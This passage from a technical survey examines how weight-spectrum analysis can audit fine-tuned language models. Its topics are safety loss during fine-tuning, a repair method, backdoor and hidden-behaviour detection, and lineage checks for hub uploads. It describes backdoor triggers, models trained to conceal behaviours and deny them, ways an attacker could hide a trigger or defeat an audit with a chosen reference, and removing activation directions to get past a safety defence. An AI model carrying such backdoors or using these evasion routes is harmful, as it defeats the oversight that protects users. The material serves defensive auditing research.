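where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction of change. They assume that a few directions are far more sensitive than the rest. A random update in billions of dimensions would almost entirely miss them, and the first gradient of a harmless task, g, may miss them too.

The gradient changes as the weights move, however. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, then after a short training time t

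θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Even if g has no part in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Call the length of that part γ. The drift into the sensitive directions is then about ½γt², and if λ is the smallest sensitivity among them, the loss of safety is at least about

½ λ (½ γ t²)² = λγ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would multiply this by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a bound that grows in the same way, but it covers only early training. They call the degradation inevitable, which is true only if γ isn't zero.

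The theory doesn't establish whether the damage would show up as a spike. A sensitive direction lies in the space of all weights and is different from a singular vector of one matrix. For example, adding a small multiple of the identity to a square matrix moves the weights along a single direction in that space, yet all the singular values of the change are equal.

### Repairing a model by removing the bulk

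Abro and Tahir give a more definite answer. They argue that the spikes of an update carry the new task and the bulk does the damage, and they built a repair method, DG-Hard, on that idea. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference weights from the fine-tuned weights and compute the singular values of the difference.
2. Estimate the noise level from the median singular value.
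3. Set every singular value below the Gavish–Donoho threshold to zero.
4. Add what is left to the reference weights.

The threshold depends on β, the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer one:

τ = median × ω(β) / μ(β), with ω(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

Here μ(β) is the median singular value that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, in the same units. The threshold is 2.858 times the observed median for a square matrix, but only about twice the median for an 8192 by 3072 matrix. In one Llama feed-forward matrix of that shape, 30 of the 3,072 singular values exceeded the threshold.

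DG-Hard needs no training data and has no settings to tune. Abro and Tahir tested it on 14 models, made by fully fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. They ran nine other benchmarks on each model, for 126 results. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of these by at least three points and raised 55. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard brought it back to 81.6%.

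The natural rival is to halve the whole update, which is the same as averaging the two models' weights.

| | DG-Hard | Halving the update |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy on the trained task, relative to the fine-tuned model | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Unaffected benchmarks left within three points of the original | 85.4% | 90.2% |
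| Combined score | 83.3 | 76.4 |

DG-Hard's advantage comes mainly from keeping gains. In the medical example, halving the update repaired more of the damage than DG-Hard did, and GSM8K accuracy rose to 85.9%.

### The three safety measures

Abro and Tahir also report that DG-Hard restores safety, based on tests of six of the 14 fine-tuned models. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. XSTest measures the share of safe but alarming-sounding requests that it fails to answer fully, so lower is better. StrongREJECT rates the harmfulness of answers to forbidden requests from 0 to 1. GPT-4o judged the answers for the first two benchmarks, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged those for the third. Each cell below gives the scores before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after repair.

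| Model and task | HarmBench refusals (%) | XSTest over-refusals (%) | StrongREJECT harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.016 → 0.016 → 0.010 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 | 0.016 → 0.008 → 0.008 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 | 0.008 → 0.010 → 0.013 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 | 0.048 → 0.140 → 0.093 |
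| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 | 0.053 → 0.057 → 0.046 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 | 0.054 → 0.080 → 0.066 |

In the four cases where fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate, DG-Hard recovered 59% to 100% of the loss. It reversed about half of the rise in harmfulness for Llama on Winogrande and MedQA. The Qwen model trained on WikiQA had become too cautious, and DG-Hard moved both kinds of refusal back towards their original levels.

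The Qwen model trained on medical questions is an exception. Fine-tuning made it refuse more harmful requests, and the repaired model refused fewer than the original. The drop below the original is small, and the scores are somewhat noisy, since the unmodified Qwen model appears in three rows with refusal rates of 95, 96 and 97%. Each fine-tune used only one random seed.

DG-Hard seems to restore refusals in most cases where fine-tuning had weakened them, but that doesn't yet mean the damage was in the bulk.

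### Is the damage in the bulk?

DG-Hard removes most of the update. In the two cases where Abro and Tahir report how much remained, the repair had discarded about 90% of the update's energy (Qwen on Winogrande) and 97% (Llama on MedQA). The repaired model is therefore close to the original and should recover much of its old behaviour, whichever directions the repair removes. The right control for the safety results would be to shrink the whole update evenly to the same size, but the safety tests didn't include one.

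They did run such a control on other abilities. For Qwen fine-tuned on Winogrande, they adjusted DG-Hard to leave an update with half the original norm, and compared this with simply halving the update. DG-Hard kept far more of the gain on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (87.1% against 60.9%). But on the two benchmarks that fine-tuning had damaged, halving did slightly better on GSM8K (91.1% against 90.3%) and clearly better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (81.7% against 75.3%). This is good evidence that the gains are in the strong directions, but much weaker evidence that the damage is in the weak ones.

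Their best evidence that the bulk matters comes from a narrower edit of the same model. They removed the bulk only from the embeddings and the first feed-forward matrices of each layer, which cut the update's energy by about 39%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.1% to 87.6%, and accuracy on the trained task hardly changed. Editing the embeddings and the attention matrices instead gave a GSM8K accuracy of only 58.5%. Something in the feed-forward bulk evidently hurt arithmetic in this model, although shrinking those matrices evenly might have helped just as much.

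Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found a similar pattern for a different kind of damage. They fine-tuned three models on tasks from which a model can learn shortcuts. In one task, comments that mention certain groups of people are often labelled toxic, so a model can learn to treat any such mention as toxic. Keeping only the largest 5 to 20% of an update's singular values narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't by 23 to 68%, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. However, they picked the best cut-off for each case after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from simply moving back towards the original model.

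Altaf got the opposite result with the official post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B. The even shrinking that had outdone Timber on GSM8K also outdid a larger spectral edit, which halved the weaker directions (59% of the energy) and left an update of the same total size:

| Edit to the update | GSM8K accuracy | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | – |
| Weaker directions halved | 62.9% | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) |
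| Whole update shrunk evenly | 65.8% | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) |

Completely removing the weaker directions lowered the score on the first 300 problems by 4.2 points, so they contained something useful. On GPQA-Diamond, shrinking the whole update seemed to lower accuracy, and a stronger cut to the weaker directions did no better.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Altaf edited a company's entire post-training, which was meant to improve many abilities at once, while Abro and Tahir edited narrow fine-tunes that had done obvious harm. They also used different cut-offs. Still, the weak directions of an update aren't always disposable noise.

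A bulk that looks like noise doesn't establish the rule either, because its singular vectors could still carry information. In the Llama matrix with 30 surviving values, the discarded part closely matched the Marchenko–Pastur law, but that comparison covers only the singular values.

The LoRA results of Guo and colleagues are also a problem for the bulk explanation. Their rank-32 adapters can't contain a bulk of thousands of small singular values, yet attack success rose from 6.2% to 44.8% after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Safety can therefore decline without a bulk, though full fine-tuning may well do extra damage through the bulk it produces.

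### Small singular values in trained models

Results on whole weight matrices are another reason to doubt that small means harmless. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions, and removed a tenth of the singular values at a time. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no measurable difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards cut accuracy sharply.

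They infer that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values, and warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, though they didn't test this on an aligned model. A simpler explanation for part of the difference between pruning before and after fine-tuning is that only a model pruned before can adapt to the removal during training.

Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from some of Pythia's feed-forward matrices did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. Pythia was not fine-tuned in either case, so it had no chance to adapt, which makes this firmer evidence that small singular values can matter.

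These experiments concern the weights W, while DG-Hard edits the update ΔW. A strong direction of the update can lie along a weak direction of W, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Together, the results suggest that an auditor shouldn't ignore part of a spectrum just because its values are small.

### The dispute over a safety subspace

If safety had its own set of directions in the weights, an auditor could ignore the spikes and the bulk and measure how much of an update falls within that set. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could find such a set in the difference between a base model and its aligned version. They reported the work in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, an early version of *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*.

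Researchers trained aligned models on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then used projections to remove parts of the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, whereas if harm had its own directions, removing them should have lowered only harmfulness. For Qwen2.5-3B, training had raised GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness of its answers from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. At the middle setting, projections based on the alignment update left accuracy at 65% and harmfulness at 1.69. Projections based on a random matrix gave 64% and 1.57, so knowing the alignment directions brought no advantage.

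This can be consistent with the theory of Springer and colleagues, in which safety depends on a few sensitive directions, because those directions don't have to be exclusive to safety. In the theory, moving along them harms refusals, but the same movement could also change the model's mathematics or writing style. It can also be consistent with the work on refusal as a single direction, since refusal removal uses a direction in the model's activations, which an editor finds by comparing harmful with harmless requests.

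The result rules out using the main directions of the alignment update as an easy map of safety for auditors, but it doesn't rule out every possible safety subspace. The difference between a base model and its instruct version includes everything the developer taught it after pretraining, most of which has little to do with refusals, so its strongest directions would probably be general even if a small safety subspace existed.

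### What the auditor would see

A spike test such as Hurtado's E1 would probably pass most of these models, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely puts most of an update's energy in one direction. E1 can't detect damage spread through the bulk, and any damage in the spikes would be among those that carry the new task.

Testing for a large bulk wouldn't work either, since healthy fine-tunes have one too, and its size depends heavily on the parent model. Abro and Tahir found that the bulk held 91% of the energy in the updates to Qwen's query matrices and 2.5% in Llama's, yet both models lost refusals after training on Winogrande. The amount of training doesn't reliably predict the damage either. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned the standard Llama model, 25 steps damaged refusals slightly more than 1,250 steps did. The order reversed for the Llama model that had first learned from about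 10,000 refusals.

Even a signed comparison such as TRACE could miss an accidental loss of safety. Its harmful references come from deliberate harmful training, and an uploaded model trained on conversations or mathematics would tend to resemble TRACE's ordinary references whether or not the model still refused harmful requests.

A model that accidentally lost safety in fine-tuning may therefore have much the same spectrum as one that kept it. Sun and Troitskii report that the raw singular values of their updates looked alike across four datasets, and the spectra of Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia and code updates to Qwen had almost the same shape, but neither study measured refusals. The most direct comparison would use Abro and Tahir's Qwen models. Fine-tuning on Winogrande lowered refusals from 96% to 81%, while fine-tuning on WikiQA with the same settings raised them from 97% to 100%.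 Abro and Tahir report the bulk's share of the energy only as averages over several fine-tunes, so it isn't known whether those two models' spectra differ.

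## Reading backdoors and hidden behaviours from singular vectors

Testing a model with harmful requests can reveal that it has lost its refusals. A backdoored model can pass such a test because it misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger phrase, which testers are unlikely to type by chance. But the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are in the file even when nobody types the trigger, and several researchers have looked for them in the singular vectors of the update.

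### Monitoring activations along the top vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from what an update does to a layer's output. For the same input a, the fine-tuned matrix and the original one give outputs that differ by

ΔWa = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

The whole difference lies along the output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and those with large singular values tend to count most. If fine-tuning planted a backdoor, the trigger should push the model's activations unusually far along one of the top directions. The method has four steps:

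1. Compute ΔW for the attention-output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer.
2. Keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges.

The first two steps need only the weights, but the last two require running the model, first on about 50,000 conversations and then on every input it receives. A hub could compute the directions for each upload, but whoever deploys the model would have to do the monitoring, which detects a backdoor only when someone uses that backdoor.

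The n-th ordinary input has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction, so with t ranges to check, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For Llama 2 7B, 1,160 directions each have one range for the user's words and one for the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges and an upper bound of about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were under 1%, presumably because an unusual input sets new highs or lows in many directions at once.

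| Training method and trigger | Triggered requests flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word or a required pair | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two trigger words | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They suggest that two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. This explains little of the shortfall, because the monitor still caught only 70% when they trained a similar model with three made-up trigger words.

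Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without a reference checkpoint, using the singular vectors of W instead of those of ΔW, and the results were erratic. On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, the vectors of ΔW had caught at least 99% of triggered requests in each. The vectors of W caught 100% in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last. These figures come from looser ranges with a false positive rate of about 10%, so flagging 10% of inputs at random would have done slightly better on the last model. They suspect noise from the models' random initialisation. Another likely reason is that a small update hardly rotates the leading singular vectors of W, so those vectors mostly reflect the parent model.

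The top directions of ΔW also carry information about safety training. One tested model had extra training to scramble its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Starting its answers with a compliant phrase didn't get past this defence, but when Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from its activations, 82% of harmful requests succeeded. Anyone with both checkpoints could use the vectors this way.

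For a more open-ended audit, they passed a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. For Qwen2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did use emoji more than the others, in half of its answers to suitable prompts. But the summaries can miss parts of the training data. About 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned politics, and none of its summaries mentioned the subject. The audit would also miss a backdoor unless some of the conversations contained the trigger.

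### Keeping only the strongest direction

AuditBench, a public test set for auditing methods, has 56 models built with LoRA. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to users, and was then trained not to confess it. One way to audit these models is to keep only the top singular direction of each adapter matrix, in the hope that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confessing. Most matrices in an example adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so one direction was usually dominant.

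The auditor then runs the reduced model on 15 questions about its habits. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if one of them is right. The success rate was 85 to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The lower range is close to what other auditing methods achieve.

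The models' ability to describe themselves may explain much of this gap. Even before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the others. Direct questions would probably work poorly on a typical backdoor too, since an attacker usually trains on examples of the behaviour and has no reason to include descriptions of it.

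The method also worked poorly on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts. Another model was trained to exploit 52 biases in how its answers were scored. Keeping one direction revealed none of these biases, and keeping two or three directions revealed only three biases.

The claim that the top direction holds the behaviour and the others hold the concealment remains unproven, because weakening the adapter in any way might reduce the effect of the training against confessing. Shrinking the whole adapter evenly, or keeping only the second direction, would be a useful control.

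### The output matrix as lists of words

An auditor can sometimes interpret a direction without running the model. The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and the dot product of the direction with each row measures how strongly the direction promotes that token. The auditor can then read the top-scoring tokens as a list of words.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied this idea to the unembedding matrix. The matrix's left singular vectors already contain one number per token, so five lines of code can list the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens for the leading vector were English words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. In GPT-OSS-120B, they were punctuation and common short words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens for several vectors were Korean characters, and those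 for others included words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

Gemma's lists were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. In Qwen, several lists of brackets and punctuation became lists of Turkish, Korean and English words after instruction tuning, but the offensive lists were present in both versions. Miyashita concludes that alignment training doesn't remove offensive content and recommends the method as a safety check before release.

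The change in Qwen may be partly an artefact, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Replacing u and v by −u and −v leaves the matrix unchanged but makes the lowest-scoring tokens the highest-scoring ones. Miyashita lists only the positive end of each vector, so a flipped sign would produce a completely different list. Qwen's singular values are also close together after the first, falling only from 22.9 to 14.3 over the next nineteen, and a small update can mix vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. Listing both ends and comparing whole groups of vectors would show how much of the change is real.

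The offensive lists are also weak evidence about safety. A model needs some representation of offensive words to recognise them in a request, and their presence in the output matrix doesn't mean the model will use them. The lists seem to reflect pretraining data more than alignment.

### A one-page summary of a weight change

Word lists are more useful for finding a backdoor when they come from the update. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could find a backdoor by reading one page of these lists. The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the prompt contained the trigger, a backdoored model changed the ending of the web address from .test to .invalid, which sent the request to a different host.

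A fixed script generates the page, which has two tables, from the weights. For each update to a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the first table lists the tokens that align best with the update's top 16 output directions. Because the signs of these directions are arbitrary, the table can show that the update affects a token but not whether it makes the token more likely.

The second table keeps the sign. The script takes 115 tokens from a few example answers and feeds each token's embedding through the last layer's feed-forward block, once with the old weights and once with the new. It then lists the tokens whose scores rise most. In one backdoored model, the update raised the score of "invalid" in the row for "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did.

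Bulut added the second table because the singular vectors missed too much. In three models used to develop the method, the top 16 directions held only 15 to 19% of the energy of a typical feed-forward update. These directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only ten of the 17 backdoored development models.

GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, then read each page along with a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged a model if it judged that the update probably did something else that mattered for security. The last column gives one-sided 95% upper bounds on the false positive rate.

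| Fine-tuned models | Flagged | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 of 47 (85%) | – |
| Clean | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | 4.1% |
| Clean, some tasks openly ask for .invalid addresses | 2 of 320 (0.6%) | 2.0% |
| Clean, every task with the trigger phrase openly asks for them | 3 of 320 (0.9%) | 2.4% |

GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all 40 cases. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief permitted the redirect. A score based on singular values alone couldn't distinguish permitted redirects from unpermitted ones, because it has no information about what the change does.

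The last two rows of the table were meant to test whether GPT-6 Astra would mistake a word from the training data for a hidden rule. They are less reassuring than they look because "invalid" appeared on only two of the 736 pages for these kinds of models.

The method also works best on the backdoor it was designed for. It found 14 of 16 redirects to a new ending, .localhost, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged two of 16 models with harmful backdoors that another language model had proposed. In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, it flagged all nine models with the original redirect and none of 27 clean ones.

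### A simple script and twelve forward passes

Bulut could not show that GPT-6 Astra was better than a short script reading the same page. The script looks for an unfamiliar word at a position that belongs to a web address. It also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but raised more false alarms, flagging 26 of the 320 ordinary clean models. Across all the main test groups, including those with different briefs, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script. The interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 9.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

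Running the models found more backdoors than reading their weights. Bulut gave the parent and the fine-tuned model six ordinary tasks with the answers supplied, twelve forward passes in total, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and one of 160 clean ones. Reading the weights had found 40 of the 47, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The difference was much clearer for LoRA adapters, where GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the token lists and none from the weight summaries. These adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the second table of the summary empty.

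None of the six tasks contained the trigger. The comparison worked because the backdoor also changed the model's behaviour when the trigger was absent. The fine-tuned model still wrote the correct address, but it gave "invalid" a higher probability than its parent model did. A backdoor with less effect on ordinary behaviour would be harder to find this way.

### Looking for the trigger itself

The weight summary can show what a backdoor does but not what sets it off. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the early matrices that read from the residual stream. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the parent model to find the token's typical input x at a given layer, and then computes how strongly the update acts on it:

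‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + …

Each token's score uses every input direction of the update, weighted by its singular value. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning amplifies mostly the same tokens whatever the data. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same parent and ranks the tokens by how far they stand out.

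The method ranks tokens without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, built from two small parents (SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium), the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The scores detect a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

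### What vectors add to values

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined the singular values and singular vectors of LoRA adapters that make a model write "HACKED" when the input contains a trigger. Their classifier uses five statistics. Four describe the size and concentration of the singular values, and the fifth describes how heavy-tailed the update's entries are. The classifier labelled every test adapter correctly for all three parent models.

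For Llama 3.2 3B, they also translated the top output direction of one matrix into a list of 20 words and recorded where "HACKED" or a variant first appeared. If none appeared, they recorded position 21.

| Share of training examples with the backdoor | Average position of the word |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.4 |
| 3% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 4.8 |

At 1%, the classifier still identified the backdoored adapters, but the word was almost always missing from the list. The statistics were the more sensitive test here, though fitting the classifier took hundreds of labelled adapters, and it outputs only a score. When the word list does work, it suggests what the backdoor does, which gives an auditor something specific to test.

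Singular values can't do this, because they measure only how strong and how concentrated a change is. The clean adapters in this experiment came from ordinary tasks such as answering questions and writing code, but a harmless adapter that teaches one narrow habit, such as ending every answer with a company's name, might have singular values much like those of a backdoored one. Hurtado's E1 has the same weakness. TRACE uses direction, but it required examples of backdoored updates to detect others. A list of words requires no such examples, and if the company's name appeared in it, an auditor could probably tell that the change was harmless.

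## Screening uploaded fine-tunes by their weights

Suppose someone uploads a model to a public hub and describes it as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To compute most of the scores in the preceding sections, the hub would have to confirm that Llama is the parent model, get a trustworthy copy of it and subtract its weights from the upload's. It would then need a threshold for the score and a policy for uploads that exceed it.

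### What Hugging Face checks now

Hugging Face already scans uploads for files that could harm the computer that loads them. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scanner that checks every file whenever someone commits a change and warns users if a file is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* covers a tool from the security company JFrog that looks for malicious code inside model files. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, has also connected its tools to the hub. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests needn't contain any malicious code, so it can pass all of these scans.

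Many such models are openly labelled. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a removal tool). In October, Hugging Face took down one that its creator had marketed for offensive cyberattacks, but left up other edited models by the same creator. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and removing refusals doesn't by itself show such a purpose. A weight screen would add little for models whose names already describe the edit, but would be more useful for uploads that don't mention it.

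### Finding the parent

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name a model's parent in its metadata. The field is optional, and the hub doesn't verify it, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found no information about parentage for over 60% of the hub's models. Checking by hand is impractical, since the hub had 3.27 million models on 23 November 2026, about 442,000 of them tagged for text generation.

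Those figures come from *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), which also audited 101 of the parent labels. It measures an angle between two models' weights, from 0 for copies to 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated models. Two of the 101 models were at a right angle to their stated parents.

Ritch also found models that were related to the stated parent but much closer to another model. Eight were listed as fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, which is instruction-tuned, but were closest to its base version. They differed from the base by about 0.09% of the size of the weights and from the stated parent by 9.5%. If an auditor subtracted the stated parent's weights, the uploaders' own training would account for only about a ten-thousandth of the energy in the difference. The rest would be Qwen's official instruction tuning, with the sign reversed.

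### Why attention products survive a rewrite

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter its weights without changing its behaviour. For example, they could double every entry of a layer's value matrix and halve every entry of its attention-output matrix. The changes cancel, but the singular values of both matrices are different.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, get around this by computing the singular values of products of matrices. Their method is called GhostSpec. An attention head compares a query W_q x with a key W_k y by taking their dot product, xᵀW_qᵀW_k y, so only the product W_qᵀW_k matters. Someone can replace W_q with PW_q and W_k with (Pᵀ)⁻¹W_k, where P is an invertible matrix, but the product stays the same:

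(PW_q)ᵀ(Pᵀ)⁻¹W_k = W_qᵀPᵀ(Pᵀ)⁻¹W_k = W_qᵀW_k

The value and output matrices behave in the same way. Replacing W_v with CW_v and W_o with W_oC⁻¹ gives

(W_oC⁻¹)(CW_v) = W_oW_v

Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the token's position. This restricts the choice of P, but P still cancels. Rotating the whole residual stream by a rotation R changes each product M to RᵀMR, which has the same singular values as M.

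GhostSpec takes the leading singular values of both products in every layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and measures how much they differ between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, it finds the best match between their layers. A scaled copy and a permuted copy of Llama 2 7B both scored 0.976 for similarity to the original. A simpler method that compares the weights directly gave 0.597 for the scaled copy and 0.386 for the permuted one.

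However, the hub would have to undo any such rewrite before subtracting the base model's weights. Otherwise, in the example of doubling and halving, the update to the value matrix would look as large as the matrix itself, even though the model behaves exactly as before. Zhang and Goldstein (2026) offer a partial solution in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They find the rotation that best aligns two models' token embeddings, which can reveal how someone permuted the weights, and calculate how likely such a close alignment would be by chance.

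### How accurate lineage tests are

GhostSpec's two versions reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973 on 55 pairs of models. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a method finds with the share of its matches that are correct. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same pairs, so scores on new pairs would probably be lower.

Other methods do about as well. Zhang and Goldstein report perfect accuracy on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for this task. On another set of 150 pairs, Spanner had an AUROC of 0.991 and missed two related pairs. One was Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it extensively to imitate a teacher model. The other was probably a labelling error in the benchmark.

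modelDNA is the closest to a working hub tool. It reads 32 short blocks from each matrix, always in the same positions for a given layer and matrix type, so a scan of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes instead of a 15-gigabyte download. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents, and it ranked the right parent first every time. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were independent, a true false positive rate of almost 3% could produce this result.

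Identifying a model's family is easier than identifying the exact checkpoint. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the effective ranks of one type of feed-forward matrix across a model's depth. Unrelated models had similarities of at most 0.229, and ordinary relatives at least 0.973. But Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version had a similarity of 1.0000, so this fingerprint, like the exponent alpha, can't distinguish them. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) similarly concludes from over 110 pairs that singular values separate model families, but that distinguishing fine-tunes of the same base requires the singular vectors.

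A hub could therefore use a fingerprint to identify an upload's model family, then measure the distance from the upload to each official checkpoint in that family. The eight mislabelled Qwen models show that the second step can give a clear result.

### Who vouches for the reference

An uploader who can choose the reference model can defeat the audit without any training. Hurtado tested two models with their refusals removed, using as the reference another refusal-removed model from the same family. Both passed the combined test of weights and activations because the upload and the reference contained similar edits, which largely cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. If the reference is a copy of the upload, the computed update is exactly zero.

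Hurtado concludes that the reference must come with a hash signed by its publisher. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash. The signature shows that the publisher, not the uploader, vouched for that file. Signing the parent's exact revision would also help, because Altaf found an official OLMo release whose real parent was on a side branch of the repository. A signature can't show that an upload came from the signed model, so the hub also needs the lineage test.

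Sometimes the parent isn't available at all. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show how to reconstruct it from several fine-tunes whose LoRA updates are merged into the weights. Each fine-tune is the same unknown matrix W plus its own low-rank update. The method begins by averaging the fine-tunes to get a first guess at W, and then repeats two steps:

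1. Subtract the guess from each fine-tune and keep only the strongest few singular directions of the difference, as an estimate of that fine-tune's update.
2. Subtract each estimated update from its fine-tune, and average the results to get a better guess.

Recovering the parent's weights from several LoRA fine-tunes takes under five minutes for Mistral 7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, without running the model. Horwitz and colleagues present the method as an attack because it could recover an unaligned model from several LoRA-aligned versions. Its weakness for an audit is that no publisher vouches for the recovered weights. If all the fine-tunes contain the same refusal edit, the method will treat that edit as part of the parent.

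### Precision and merges

Before scoring the update, the hub has to check how the upload is stored. Besides the rounding floor for 16-bit files, it has to account for compression error in quantised models, which use eight or fewer bits per weight. In Ritch's measurements, compressing a model to four bits moved it by an angle of 0.258, compared with a median of 0.141 for 59 fine-tunes. The compression error can therefore be larger than the change from training that the hub wants to examine. Eight-bit compression moved the model by only 0.020. A hub could compress the reference in the same way before subtracting, so that unchanged weights cancel, but this works only if it can reproduce the uploader's compression settings.

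Merges need separate treatment because they have more than one parent. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions from modelDNA's samples. If x₀ is the shared base model, x₁ and x₂ are two fine-tunes of it and y is the merge, they fit

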